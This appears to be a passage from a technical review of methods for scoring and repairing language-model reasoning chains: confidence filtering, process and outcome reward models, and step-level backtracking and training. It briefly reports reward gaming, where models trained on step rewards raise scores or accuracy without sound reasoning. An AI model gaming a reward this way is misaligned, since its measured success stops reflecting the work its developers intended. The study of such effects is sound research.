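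The appendix of the DeepConf paper compares the scores more fairly because it applies the same filter to each. Fu and colleagues tested five open models on four mathematics contests and three of those models on a set of graduate science questions, for a total of 23 model-dataset pairs. They generated 4,096 chains per problem, drew 512 at random for each vote, and averaged the results over 64 draws. Majority voting averaged 83.0% accuracy across the 23 pairs.

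| Score used for weighting and filtering | Keep all chains | Keep 90% | Keep 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-chain mean | 83.0% | 83.1% | 83.9% |
| Lowest window | 83.0% | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| Bottom 10% of windows | 83.0% | 82.6% | 84.0% |
| Tail | 83.2% | 83.3% | 84.5% |
| First 10% of the chain | 83.0% | 82.9% | 81.9% |

Weighting alone makes almost no difference, probably because the chains have similar confidence values. A chain with a confidence of 15 counts only 7% more than one with 14, so weighting can change the answer only when the vote is very close. Nearly all the gain comes from discarding 90% of the chains.

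Under that filter, the lowest window beats the whole-chain mean by half a percentage point on average. The entire difference comes from one pair, GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT25 (a high-school contest), where the lowest window got 92.0% and the mean got 80.3%. Over the other 22 pairs, both scores average 84.1%. The lowest window did better in 11 of the 23 pairs and the mean in 10, with two ties.

The results on HMMT25 show how much the ranking depends on the model. All columns except majority voting use the 10% filter.

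| Model | Majority voting | Whole-chain mean | Lowest window | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 69.6% | 84.3% | 79.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 62.2% | 63.1% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.3% | 62.4% | 64.4% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.9% | 86.5% | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.9% | 80.3% | 92.0% | 88.9% |

On HMMT25, the whole-chain mean beat the lowest window by more than five points for DeepSeek-8B but trailed it by almost twelve for GPT-OSS-120B, where plain majority voting beat all three filtered scores. The benchmark has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Repeating the vote 64 times reduces the variation caused by which chains are drawn, but not the uncertainty from testing on so few problems.

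Filtering by the lowest window beat majority voting in 16 of the 23 pairs. Three of those pairs, all with 8-billion-parameter models, accounted for two thirds of the total gain. The filter slightly lowered accuracy on average over the eight pairs with GPT-OSS models. Accuracy fell most for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, from 82.6% to 77.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to problems on which the model's most confident chains share a wrong answer.

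The best share of chains to keep also varies. For Qwen3-32B on HMMT25, keeping 25% of chains gave 67.3% accuracy at the best number of samples, compared with 64.4% for keeping 10%. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, keeping 90% gave the highest accuracy, which fell steadily as the share shrank. Finding the best share directly requires labelled problems.

Making the score more local by using smaller windows reduced accuracy in these tests. With the 10% filter, using the lowest-confidence window gave an average accuracy of 84.4% at 2,048 tokens, 84.0% at 1,024 and 83.5% at 512. A short window is more likely to pick up a harmless burst of uncertainty, such as a point where the model could proceed in several ways.

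### Stopping weak chains early

Local scores have a clearer advantage in saving compute. A chain's lowest window score cannot rise as the chain grows. Once one window falls below the threshold, the finished chain will fail the filter, so the program can stop generating it. A whole-chain mean can recover after a weak stretch, and the tail score can't be computed until the chain ends.

DeepConf uses this property in three stages:

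1. **Warm-up.** The model writes 16 complete chains for the problem. The program sets the threshold so that either the top 10% or the top 90% of them would pass.
2. **Cutting chains short.** The model writes more chains, and the program stops each one as soon as a window falls below the threshold.
3. **Stopping at consensus.** The program stops sampling when the leading answer has at least 95% of the total vote weight, or when it reaches the limit of 512 chains.

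With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the strict version used 49 million tokens instead of 323 million, or 84.7% fewer. Its accuracy was 97.9%, compared with 97.1% for majority voting. Across the three models and four contests in the main comparison, the strict version used 44% to 85% fewer tokens, and the lenient version used 19% to 59% fewer.

Much of this saving has nothing to do with local confidence. The table separates the two kinds of stopping for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024.

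| Method | Tokens (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting over 512 full chains | 200 | 84.8% |
| Lenient threshold, cutting chains short | 194 | 86.4% |
| The same, with stopping at consensus | 88 | 86.4% |
| Strict threshold, cutting chains short | 140 | 89.5% |
| The same, with stopping at consensus | 66 | 89.5% |

Cutting chains short saved 3% of the tokens with the lenient threshold and 30% with the strict one. Stopping at consensus then more than halved the remaining tokens. Majority voting could also stop at consensus, without any confidence score, but the baseline always generated all 512 chains. Local scores alone saved more for DeepSeek-8B, cutting more than half of the tokens with the strict threshold.

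The strict threshold depends on only one or two chains, the top 10% of 16, but doubling the warm-up to 32 chains changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 15 settings tested. The warm-up limits the saving when few chains are allowed, since a system with a limit of 32 must always write the first 16 in full.

Step-by-step search, such as beam search, uses scores to decide which unfinished chains to continue. These scores can come from confidence or a trained scorer. Suppose two partial chains for the pen problem reach step 3, one with a discount of 34 and the other with 36. If the second scores higher, the program can drop the first before the model writes its subtraction step.

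Once a search drops a partial chain, the model can no longer correct any mistakes in it. The search needs to predict whether a partial chain will lead to the right answer, so a scorer trained on rollouts is better suited to search than to finding invalid steps.

### What the end of the chain reveals

DeepConf's tail score did as well as its lowest-window score, while filtering by confidence in the first tenth of the chain made the results worse. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, examined this pattern with NeuralConf, a small network that predicts from a chain's token confidences whether its answer is right. The network takes up to 2,048 confidence values from the end of the chain as input, but not the question, the text or the answer.

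The study sampled 128 chains per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and science and mathematics questions from MMLU. When the network received only a 64-token window, windows near the end of the chain generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than earlier windows. Inputs from the end also worked better than inputs of the same length from the beginning. The model has usually produced an answer by the end, so its confidence there partly reflects how the whole attempt went. This fits Cochran's finding that entropy after the last step was about as informative as the full trajectory.

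The signal extends beyond the last few sentences, however. NeuralConf's AUROC generally rose as it saw more of the chain, up to the full 2,048 tokens. NeuralConf also had a higher AUROC than the plain tail average at every length on these three datasets, so the pattern of rises and falls in confidence contains information that an average loses.

That extra information barely changed the chosen answers. The table compares accuracy on 300 test questions per dataset.

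| Method, with 128 chains | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Tail, keep 90% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| Tail, keep 10% | 92.3% | 93.7% | 74.7% |
| Bottom 10% of windows, keep 10% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| NeuralConf, weighted voting | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

NeuralConf was the most accurate on all three datasets, but it beat majority voting by only about two questions on GSM8K and MMLU and one on MATH. Its training also required 600 labelled questions per dataset, while the other methods used none.

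The strict DeepConf filter scored below majority voting on every dataset, by seven or eight points on MMLU. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller budget, since 10% of 128 chains leaves only about 13 votes, compared with about 51 in the original tests. They did not compare the filter with 13 chains picked at random, so the drop could also have occurred because wrong chains had higher confidence scores. The gains from strict filtering with 512 chains do not reliably predict its performance with fewer.

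Confidence was less informative on ReClor, a set of reading and logic questions with tempting wrong options. NeuralConf and the tail score were only modestly better than chance with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but both did better with a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Trained scorers and best-of-N

A trained scorer can judge the content of a chain as well as the model's confidence in it. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues made the classic case for process reward models (PRMs) with a best-of-N test. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. A PRM scored every step and multiplied the scores, while an outcome reward model (ORM) gave each solution a single score. The PRM's top-ranked solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM was only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions.

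The two scorers had different training data, so this result alone couldn't show that step labels were responsible. The ORM learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many solutions as the PRM, whose solutions were chosen because they were convincing but wrong.

In a controlled test, Lightman and colleagues used a large process reward model to label solutions, then trained three kinds of much smaller scorer on the same solutions. One kind learned from labels for each step up to the first error, another learned only whether all the steps were right, and the third learned only whether the final answer was right. When choosing among 500 solutions, the scorers trained on step labels were the most accurate at every amount of training data.

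Giving each solution a single label for whether its reasoning was sound also worked noticeably better than giving it a single label for whether its answer was right. Some of the PRM's advantage over an ordinary ORM therefore comes from cleaner labels, because checking only the answer also marks solutions that are right by luck as correct.

On 234 questions from exams that were new at the time, the PRM got 72.9% right when choosing among 100 solutions per question, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting. On the calculus questions, the ORM scored 68.9%, below the 80.0% for majority voting. A weak scorer can become less accurate with more samples, because each extra solution may be a wrong one that it overrates. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of solutions grew, while the PRM's did not.

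Later scorers had more trouble beating majority voting. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained three scorers, one each on rollout, judge and human labels. None did better than a majority vote over eight solutions, although at least one of the eight was right for 74.7% of the problems. The rollout-trained scorer was slightly better than the human-trained one at choosing answers but much worse at locating errors. The judge-trained scorer came between them in both tests, with a best-of-8 accuracy of 65.3%.

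The differences in best-of-8 accuracy are small, and a scorer trained on an older set of rollout labels came last in both tests, so being bad at finding errors does not in itself help a scorer choose answers. But the results show that best-of-N is a poor test of whether a scorer can check steps.

Best-of-N evaluation checks only the final answer. Suppose the only chain that reaches the correct answer, 108, is the lucky variant of the pen chain, which subtracts a discount of 34 from 144 and gets 108. A good step scorer rejects this chain because its last two steps are wrong, so it chooses another chain and fails the test. A lenient scorer that accepts the errors passes. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues warn that such leniency inflates best-of-N results.

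They also found that many existing process reward models (PRMs) give their lowest score to the step with the final answer. If the chain score is the minimum of the step scores, such a PRM in effect scores the outcome, even though it outputs a number for every step. This can be a sensible way to choose answers, but it makes the name "process reward model" misleading.

### Outcome and process scorers beyond mathematics

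Mathematics has clear steps and a large set of human step labels, so results there may not hold for law or biology. Lee and colleagues trained four kinds of scorer from the same 14-billion-parameter model and tested them on all 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro. Two output scores directly. The other two write a critique of the chain and then a verdict, and the score is the probability of "yes" in that verdict, averaged over ten critiques per chain.

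The table gives best-of-16 accuracy, averaged here over chains from five models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The times are for chains from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Scorer | How it judges a chain | Accuracy | Seconds per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Counts answers | 59.1% | None |
| Direct ORM | One score for the chain | 65.6% | 0.0005 |
| Direct PRM | One score per step, then the minimum | 65.4% | 0.0005 |
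| Writing ORM | A free critique, then one verdict | 69.2% | 0.0571 |
| Writing PRM | Verdicts up to the first error, then one for the chain | 65.5% | 0.0306 |

The direct ORM and PRM were practically equal, and the writing ORM was clearly the best on chains from each of the five models. With 16 samples, the writing PRM did as well as the two direct scorers but took about 60 times as long. The paper describes the writing PRM as uncompetitive, which is fair only for small numbers of samples.

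The writing ORM takes more than 100 times as long as the direct ORM, so a fair comparison might give the direct ORM more chains to choose from. More chains probably wouldn't close the accuracy gap quickly. On chains from Llama-3.1-8B, the direct ORM's accuracy rose from 64.0% with 8 chains to 64.9% with 16, while the writing ORM got 67.6% with 8.

In mathematics, Lee and colleagues found that the direct PRM beat the direct ORM, as in earlier work. However, the training labels also differed between the two experiments. The mathematics scorers were trained on PRM800K's human labels, while the MMLU-Pro scorers were trained on step labels generated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Relabelling those steps with a different model changed about 60% of the labels and raised the direct PRM's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B chains from 65.6% to 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the direct ORM. Poor step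 labels may therefore explain part of the PRM's weakness outside mathematics.

Lee and colleagues also blame the length of the chains. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is right, given that the earlier steps are, and $\hat u_t$ the PRM's estimate. If the PRM multiplies its estimates, the error in the logarithm of the chain score is the sum of the errors for the steps:

$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\ln\hat u_t-\ln u_t\right),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]\ge(\sigma^2-2k\rho)\,T$$

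Here $\sigma^2$ is a lower limit on the average variance of the step errors. Errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated, and $\rho$ limits how far nearby errors can cancel. If the errors are independent and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the typical error is at least 0.2 for a chain of 4 steps and at least 1.0 for a chain of 100. An error of 1.0 means the chain score is wrong by a factor of about 2.7.

The paper contrasts this with an ORM, but its proof assumes that the ORM's error has a limit that doesn't depend on chain length. A real ORM might also be less accurate on long chains, and only experiments can show by how much. The proof also concerns the product of the step scores, while the experiments used the minimum.

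The experiments partly support the argument. PRMs got worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones as the number of steps grew, and ORMs were less affected. The writing PRM's gain over majority voting tended to be smaller in subjects with longer chains (correlation −0.61). For the direct PRM the correlation was −0.06, so chain length does not seem to explain how its results vary across subjects.

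Recovered errors are another possible cause. A writing PRM stops at the first error, so in the recovered variant of the pen chain it would never reach the line that corrects the discount. Both kinds of PRM did especially badly at judging the answers of ProcessBench chains that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Lee and colleagues call these chains "aha" moments, although the definition also covers lucky answers and harmless slips.

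The ORMs used the intermediate steps as well as the final answer, even though they did not score each step. When the researchers replaced those steps with steps from other chains, the ORMs' performance on these cases dropped sharply.

The filter on the writing PRM's training data also removed many long chains. Lee and colleagues kept a critique only if its verdicts matched the labels on every step up to the first error, and long chains have more steps on which to disagree. The filter kept 28% of the chains, compared with 51% for the writing ORM, which had to match only one label. Relaxing the rule raised the share to 45.5% but improved best-of-16 accuracy only from 64.3% to 64.8%. The writing ORM reached 70.0% on the same chains, so the missing long chains account for little of the gap between the two models.

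A different training target might help PRMs outside mathematics. *ContextPRM* (2025) trains its scorer on whether each step follows coherently from its context, rather than whether it is correct, and reports consistent gains in non-mathematical subjects. Coherence transfers between subjects more easily than specialist knowledge, but a coherent chain can still start from a false fact.

### One verdict after checking the steps

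The writing ORM counts as an outcome model because it learns from one label per chain and gives one score, but it is prompted to verify the solution step by step, and it discusses individual steps before giving a verdict. Its success is therefore weak evidence against checking steps. It suggests that a judge does better when it can examine the steps freely than when it must give a verdict on each one and stop at the first error.

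*ScalePRM* trains its judges on step labels, but they give a verdict on every step and then a final yes or no for the whole chain. The final verdict comes after the step verdicts in the same text, so it can depend on them, but no fixed formula connects them. In effect, the judge has learned its own rule for combining step verdicts. It could accept a chain with a harmless slip, which taking the minimum step score would reject.

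The paper tested one version that gives only verdicts and another that also explains each verdict. The explanations did not help locate errors. The version without them scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, and the version with them scored 65.7. But the version with explanations worked better as a reward for training another model, where only its final verdict counted. Explaining each step may therefore improve judgement of the whole chain more than judgement of the steps.

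How the judges' training labels were made also mattered less than one might expect. Each label came from 16 readings of a solution. Voting only on the final verdict, then copying one reading that agreed with the majority, gave an F1 of 66.6, less than a point below voting on each step. A single reading gave 63.9, so only about a quarter of the gain came from voting on each step, and the rest came from reading the solution several times.

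## Repairing an answer from the flagged step

If every sampled answer is wrong, the system needs a new answer because choosing among the existing ones can't help. Suppose a scorer flags step 3 of the pen chain, the discount of 34 dollars. The system can tell the model that step 3 looks doubtful and ask for a revised solution. It can also backtrack by deleting everything from step 3 onward and having the model continue from the 144-dollar total, or it can discard the chain and start again. Feedback and backtracking require the location of the error, but starting again requires only a judgment of the whole chain.

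When a system backtracks, a flag that comes too late does more harm than one that comes too early. If the scorer flags step 2 by mistake, the model only has to recalculate 144. If it flags step 4, the model continues from text that still contains the wrong discount and will probably arrive at 110 again. Starting over avoids this risk but throws away the correct steps. Locating the error is therefore useful only if keeping the earlier steps saves work or makes a right answer more likely.

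### Telling the model which step is doubtful

Liu and colleagues tested feedback based on Stepwise Confidence Attribution, which scores steps by their agreement with correct solutions. They gave a model one more try at MoreHopQA questions it had answered wrongly. In one prompt, they told the model only that its previous answer was wrong. The other prompt also included the earlier chain and a list of its low-confidence steps.

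The step-level prompt raised the share of corrected answers by up to 13.5%. The paper's wording doesn't make clear whether this is a gain in percentage points or a relative gain. For example, if the simpler prompt corrected 20% of the answers, the step-level prompt would correct 33.5% with a gain of 13.5 points, but 22.7% with a relative gain of 13.5%.

One example question asks for the palindrome closest to the year a literary magazine's publisher was founded. The publisher is a university founded in 1886, so the answer is 1881. The model used the magazine's founding year, 1977, and did not correct its answer when told only that it was wrong. When the prompt flagged the early steps that relied on the magazine's date, the model switched to the university's founding year and answered correctly.

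The gain was largest for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek and Phi-4. The step scores detected errors about equally well in Phi-4's and Llama's chains (AUROC 0.66 and 0.65), so Phi-4 probably gained more because it used the feedback better.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of locating the doubtful steps. Besides listing those steps, the longer prompt includes the model's earlier chain and instructs it to reanalyse the problem and give a different answer. Any of these could help by itself. A third prompt with the same chain and instructions but randomly flagged steps would show how much locating the doubtful ones adds.

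The experiment also does not measure the harm that repair can do. Liu and colleagues used known answers to select only wrong responses, so repair could not make a right answer wrong. A deployed system will flag some right answers by mistake. If the model were told to give a different answer and obeyed, every one of those answers would become wrong.

### Cutting the chain at the error

In 2023, Tyen and colleagues measured both repairs and damage, using reasoning chains from Google's PaLM 2 on five tasks, such as sorting words and tracking objects that people swap. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each chain for four of the tasks, and a program did most of the marking for the fifth.

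Finding the mistakes was hard for the models of the time. GPT-4, the best of the five tested, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none in 52.9% of chains when it judged each step separately, compared with 39.8% when it was asked a single question about the whole chain. However, across models, judging steps separately produced more false alarms on chains without mistakes.

Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the true locations of the mistakes. The program kept the steps before the mistake and sampled replacements for the wrong step until one differed from the original, up to a limit of eight. PaLM 2 then completed the chain from there. As a control, the program cut the chains at random places. The table shows how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong.

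| Task | Average steps | Repaired: true location | Repaired: random location | Spoiled: true location | Spoiled: random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 5.4 | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 24.5 | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

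Random cuts produced 29% to 59% as many repairs as cuts at the true error location, so retrying alone accounted for much of the benefit. The location mattered most for the bracket task, which had the longest chains. A random cut is less likely to land in a useful place when there are more steps.

Rewriting a chain from a correctly located mistake sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one, because some chains had reached the right answer despite the mistake. The estimates of how often this happened are rough because most tasks had only 45 chains with right answers, and the 11.1% for word sorting represents just five chains.

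The overall effect depends on how often the model was right to begin with. On the object-tracking task, these rates would raise an initial accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. The gains and losses cancel at an initial accuracy of about 87%.

Tyen and colleagues also simulated less accurate ways of locating mistakes, and concluded that backtracking becomes effective on most tasks when about 60% to 70% of the locations are right. For each of the five tasks, they trained a small classifier on the other four, and it was right for only 6% to 38% of chains. It was still more accurate than prompting the much larger PaLM 2 model on four of the five tasks.

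### Newer models locating their own errors

More recent models can find many of their own mistakes, at least when they write in clearly separated steps. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. They had each model write one observation, calculation or deduction at a time. If an answer key showed the result was wrong, the model had to name its first wrong step. The program then cut the chain before that step and let the model continue from there.

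The reference locations came from three larger models. Cutting the chain where the models chose removed the first error in 60% to 80% of cases. When the models instead wrote ordinary chains and had to quote the faulty passage, the cut removed the first error in only 30% to 45% of cases. It usually failed because the
 quoted passage came too late in the chain.

The reference locations are uncertain, since the three larger models identified the same step in only 51% of cases. When they differed, Samanta and colleagues used the earliest step identified. This makes the test stricter, because a cut must come before that step to count as clean.

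Continuing from an error-free prefix produced the right answer two to four times as often as continuing from one that still contained an error. Some of this difference may come from the problems themselves, because a model is more likely to find its mistake on problems that it is also more likely to solve on a second attempt.

The method raised accuracy by 20 to 40% over ordinary chains, but part of that gain came from writing in separate steps, before any correction. It also helped that the program used the answer key to decide when to stop trying. The paper leaves open whether the models correct themselves or only benefit from well-organised resampling.

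*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) is less favourable. It concludes that models have trouble locating the first error in a student's solution even when they can see the reference solution. Samanta and colleagues tested models up to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

### Repair without an answer key

The results are much worse when a model must also decide whether its answer is wrong. Samanta and colleagues tried a single self-check and three rules for combining nine checks. "Any" starts a repair if at least one check rejects the answer, "majority" if most do, and "unanimous" only if all do. The last column, calculated from the repair and damage rates, gives the starting accuracy above which each rule damages more answers than it repairs.

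| Self-check | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 68.3% | 66.9% | 6.2% | 10.9% | 36% |
| Any | 94.6% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 21.4% | 27% |
| Majority | 70.2% | 69.9% | 6.3% | 12.7% | 33% |
| Unanimous | 34.7% | 94.6% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 37% |

All four rules would lower the accuracy of a model that already gets half of its answers right. The unanimous rule spoils far fewer right answers than the others, but it also repairs far fewer wrong ones, so its break-even point is hardly better than a single check's.

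How a repair attempt ended helped predict whether it had spoiled a right answer. When the model eventually accepted its answer, the process had repaired 6.4% of wrong answers and spoiled 2.5% of right ones. When the model rejected an answer but could not find a wrong step in it, the process had repaired 2.0% of wrong answers and spoiled 51.3% of right ones. When the model ran out of attempts, the process had repaired 5.4% of wrong answers and spoiled 77.4% of right ones.

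Samanta and colleagues therefore added a safeguard that keeps a new answer only if the model accepts it and otherwise returns the original. With this safeguard, for seven of the eight models, the method beat two established self-correction methods that rewrite the solution after a critique or a series of checking questions.

The paper reports a net gain of 3.9% for accepted answers by subtracting 2.5% from 6.4%. But the 2.5% appears to be a share of the answers that were originally right, and the 6.4% a share of those that were originally wrong. If so, accepted repairs would raise accuracy only if fewer than about 72% of the accepted answers were right before repair.

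### When repair pays off

An invented example shows how these rates combine. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. A scorer flags 240 of the 300 wrong answers, and the model repairs 30% of those, which adds 72 right answers. The scorer also flags 140 of the right answers, and the model gets 20% of those wrong when rewriting them, which removes 28. The net gain is 44 right answers, so 380 rewrites raise accuracy from 70% to 74.4%.

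In general, if there are $W$ wrong and $C$ right answers, the net gain is

$$\Delta = W R g - C F d$$

where $R$ is the share of wrong answers flagged, $F$ is the share of right answers flagged, $g$ is the share of flagged wrong answers repaired and $d$ is the share of flagged right answers spoiled. The table keeps $R$ at 80%, $g$ at 30% and $d$ at 20%.

| Right at the start | Right answers flagged | Repaired | Spoiled | Net gain |
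|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 140 (20%) | 72 | 28 | +44 |
| 700 | 350 (50%) | 72 | 70 | +2 |
| 900 | 180 (20%) | 24 | 36 | −12 |
| 900 | 45 (5%) | 24 | 9 | +15 |

The criterion for flagging a step should be stricter for a more accurate model, because there are fewer errors to fix and more right answers that a repair could make wrong. The same scorer and repair method that adds 44 right answers at a starting accuracy of 70% loses 12 at 90%.

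The same formula shows that step-level flags can help a system repair answers but hurt when used to choose which answers to rewrite. Suppose that knowing the location of the error raises the repair rate from 30% to 40%. If the system rewrites every chain that has a flagged step, and each sound step has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will rewrite about 341 of the 700 right answers when chains have 13 steps. It then gains 96 right answers and loses 68, for a net gain of 28, less than the original 44. If the system uses a whole-chain score to choose which answers to rewrite and uses the step scores only to choose where to cut, the net gain is 68.

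A fair test of any repair method should also compare it with other uses of the same compute. The compute for the 380 rewrites could instead go to extra samples and a vote on the questions where the model's uncertainty seems highest.

### Using the flagged step as a restart point in training

A wrong step can also show where a model should practise. One common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several solutions to a problem and rewards each according to its final answer. If $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, the solution gets an advantage of

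$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes every token in a solution more likely if the solution's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of four solutions to the pen problem is right, it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. If the original pen chain is one of those three, training penalizes its two correct calculations as strongly as its wrong discount.

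Restarting a failed solution partway through can show more precisely which part caused the failure. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) have the model find the first wrong step in a failed solution and sample four new continuations from just before it. These continuations share the same opening, so any difference in their results must come from what follows. Training on them therefore changes only the probabilities of the new tokens. The method also uses four complete solutions to the same problem for the usual GRPO signal.

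They compared this method with restarts at random steps and with plain GRPO, each using about eight solutions per problem. The table shows a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on five of the ten tests, as the mean and standard deviation of three training runs. All training problems came from the same olympiad collection as the first test.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Random restarts | Self-located restarts |
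|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | 26.0% | 25.0 ± 1.5% | 25.7 ± 0.9% | 25.5 ± 1.2% |
| Strategy questions | 71.4% | 69.5 ± 2.8% | 69.6 ± 3.9% | 74.9 ± 0.2% |
| Common sense | 65.8% | 66.1 ± 16.7% | 77.7 ± 2.3% | 80.6 ± 0.9% |
| Materials science | 30.0% | 29.4 ± 5.7% | 37.5 ± 2.9% | 39.3 ± 2.6% |
| Physics | 26.6% | 26.9 ± 6.8% | 39.8 ± 13.0% | 45.5 ± 11.8% |

Self-located restarts gave the best result on seven of the ten tests for Qwen, and on six for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. But none of the methods improved Qwen's results on olympiad problems, the kind it trained on. On common sense, materials science and physics, random restarts gave Qwen most of the gain over plain GRPO that self-located restarts did. OLMo's results are stronger evidence that locating the error helps. On the same three tests, its average was lower with random restarts than with plain GRPO, and highest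 with self-located restarts.

In a separate experiment on programming problems, OLMo reached the same pass rates two to three times faster with self-located restarts than with either alternative. It was trained and tested on the same problems, with some of each problem's unit tests held back, so the speedup reflects how fast it learned those problems rather than how well it would handle new ones.

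Claude Opus 4.5 judged that about half of the self-located restarts came early enough to remove the error. At least one of the four continuations passed in 28.7% of those cases, compared with 16.3% of cases where the error remained. A better locator should therefore make training more efficient.

A theorem in the paper explains why the restart point should matter. Let $p$ be the share of the model's usual partial solutions from which some next step would improve the expected reward by at least $\tau$. Let $H$ be the number of steps and $R$ the maximum reward per step. The table compares an older training algorithm that restarts at random with a version that restarts only from the improvable partial solutions.

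| Restart points | Samples needed, up to a shared constant | Guaranteed improvement per update |
|---|---|---|
| Random | $1/(\tau^2p^2)$ | $\tau^2p^2/(8HR)$ |
| Improvable only | $1/\tau^2$ | $\tau^2p/(16HR)$ |

If one partial solution in ten is improvable ($p=0.1$), random restarts need 100 times as many samples as targeted restarts and guarantee one fifth as much improvement, because nine in ten of them start where there is little to learn. The advantage of targeted restarts shrinks as $p$ grows, and above $p=0.5$ they guarantee less improvement than random restarts.

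The theorem covers only a single update and assumes a low-compute test that always recognises an improvable point. A model that misplaces half of its restarts is far from having such a test. But the final answer still determines the reward in both versions, so a model that picks the wrong restart point wastes some samples but is not rewarded for bad reasoning.

### Using step scores as rewards

Rewarding the steps themselves is riskier, because the model may learn to get high scores instead of solving the problem. Before GRPO, Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared supervising the steps with supervising only the final answer on mathematical word problems. According to the summary in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), training on final answers needed few labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, while supervising the steps greatly reduced reasoning errors.

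Palandye and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for chains that were too long. The outcome reward depended only on the final answer. They also tried weighted mixtures of the two rewards.

| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Test accuracy |
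|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the highest accuracy, ten points higher than rewarding only the answer. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the process reward used more information because it required a worked solution for every problem. The process reward can also penalise valid steps that differ from the reference solution. A chain for the pen problem could apply the discount first and get 2.25 dollars a pen, which would not appear in a reference solution that discounts the total.

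The model trained only on steps produced worse reasoning than the model trained on answers, despite the abstract's claim that step rewards also improved reasoning. In a sample of 45 questions, 22% of its chains were logically sound, compared with 40% for the model trained on answers, and its chains differed more in length from the reference solutions. The mixture with 90% of the weight on steps did best, with 60% of its chains sound. A reward for matching individual calculations can evidently raise accuracy without making the whole argument logically sound.

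### Step scores when every answer is wrong

GRPO learns nothing from the final answers if every solution in a group gets the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. For a group of $G$ solutions that are each right with probability $p$, this happens with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

If each of eight solutions has a 5% chance of success, all eight receive the same reward 66% of the time, nearly always because every solution is wrong. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses step scores only for these all-wrong groups. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the answer checker alone decides the reward.

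When every answer in a group is wrong, a process reward model scores each step. VeriGate adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps, then compares that sum with the average over all steps in the group. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the paper's results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
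| Answer checker only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% |
| VeriGate's step rewards only | 21.7% |
| Checker, with product of step scores for all-wrong groups | 26.7% |
| Checker, with separate step scores, not summed, for all-wrong groups | 25.3% |
| Checker, with VeriGate's step rewards for all-wrong groups | 27.8% |

Replacing the checker with step scores made the model much worse, but using them only for all-wrong groups improved it. Combining the step scores into one number per solution, for all-wrong groups only, gives 1.9 of the 3.0 points gained over GRPO, so most of the improvement does not depend on giving each step its own reward. Separate step scores did worse than the combined score unless VeriGate also added up the scores of later steps.

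The paper's headline gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. The larger model's biggest relative gain was on AIME, where accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test.

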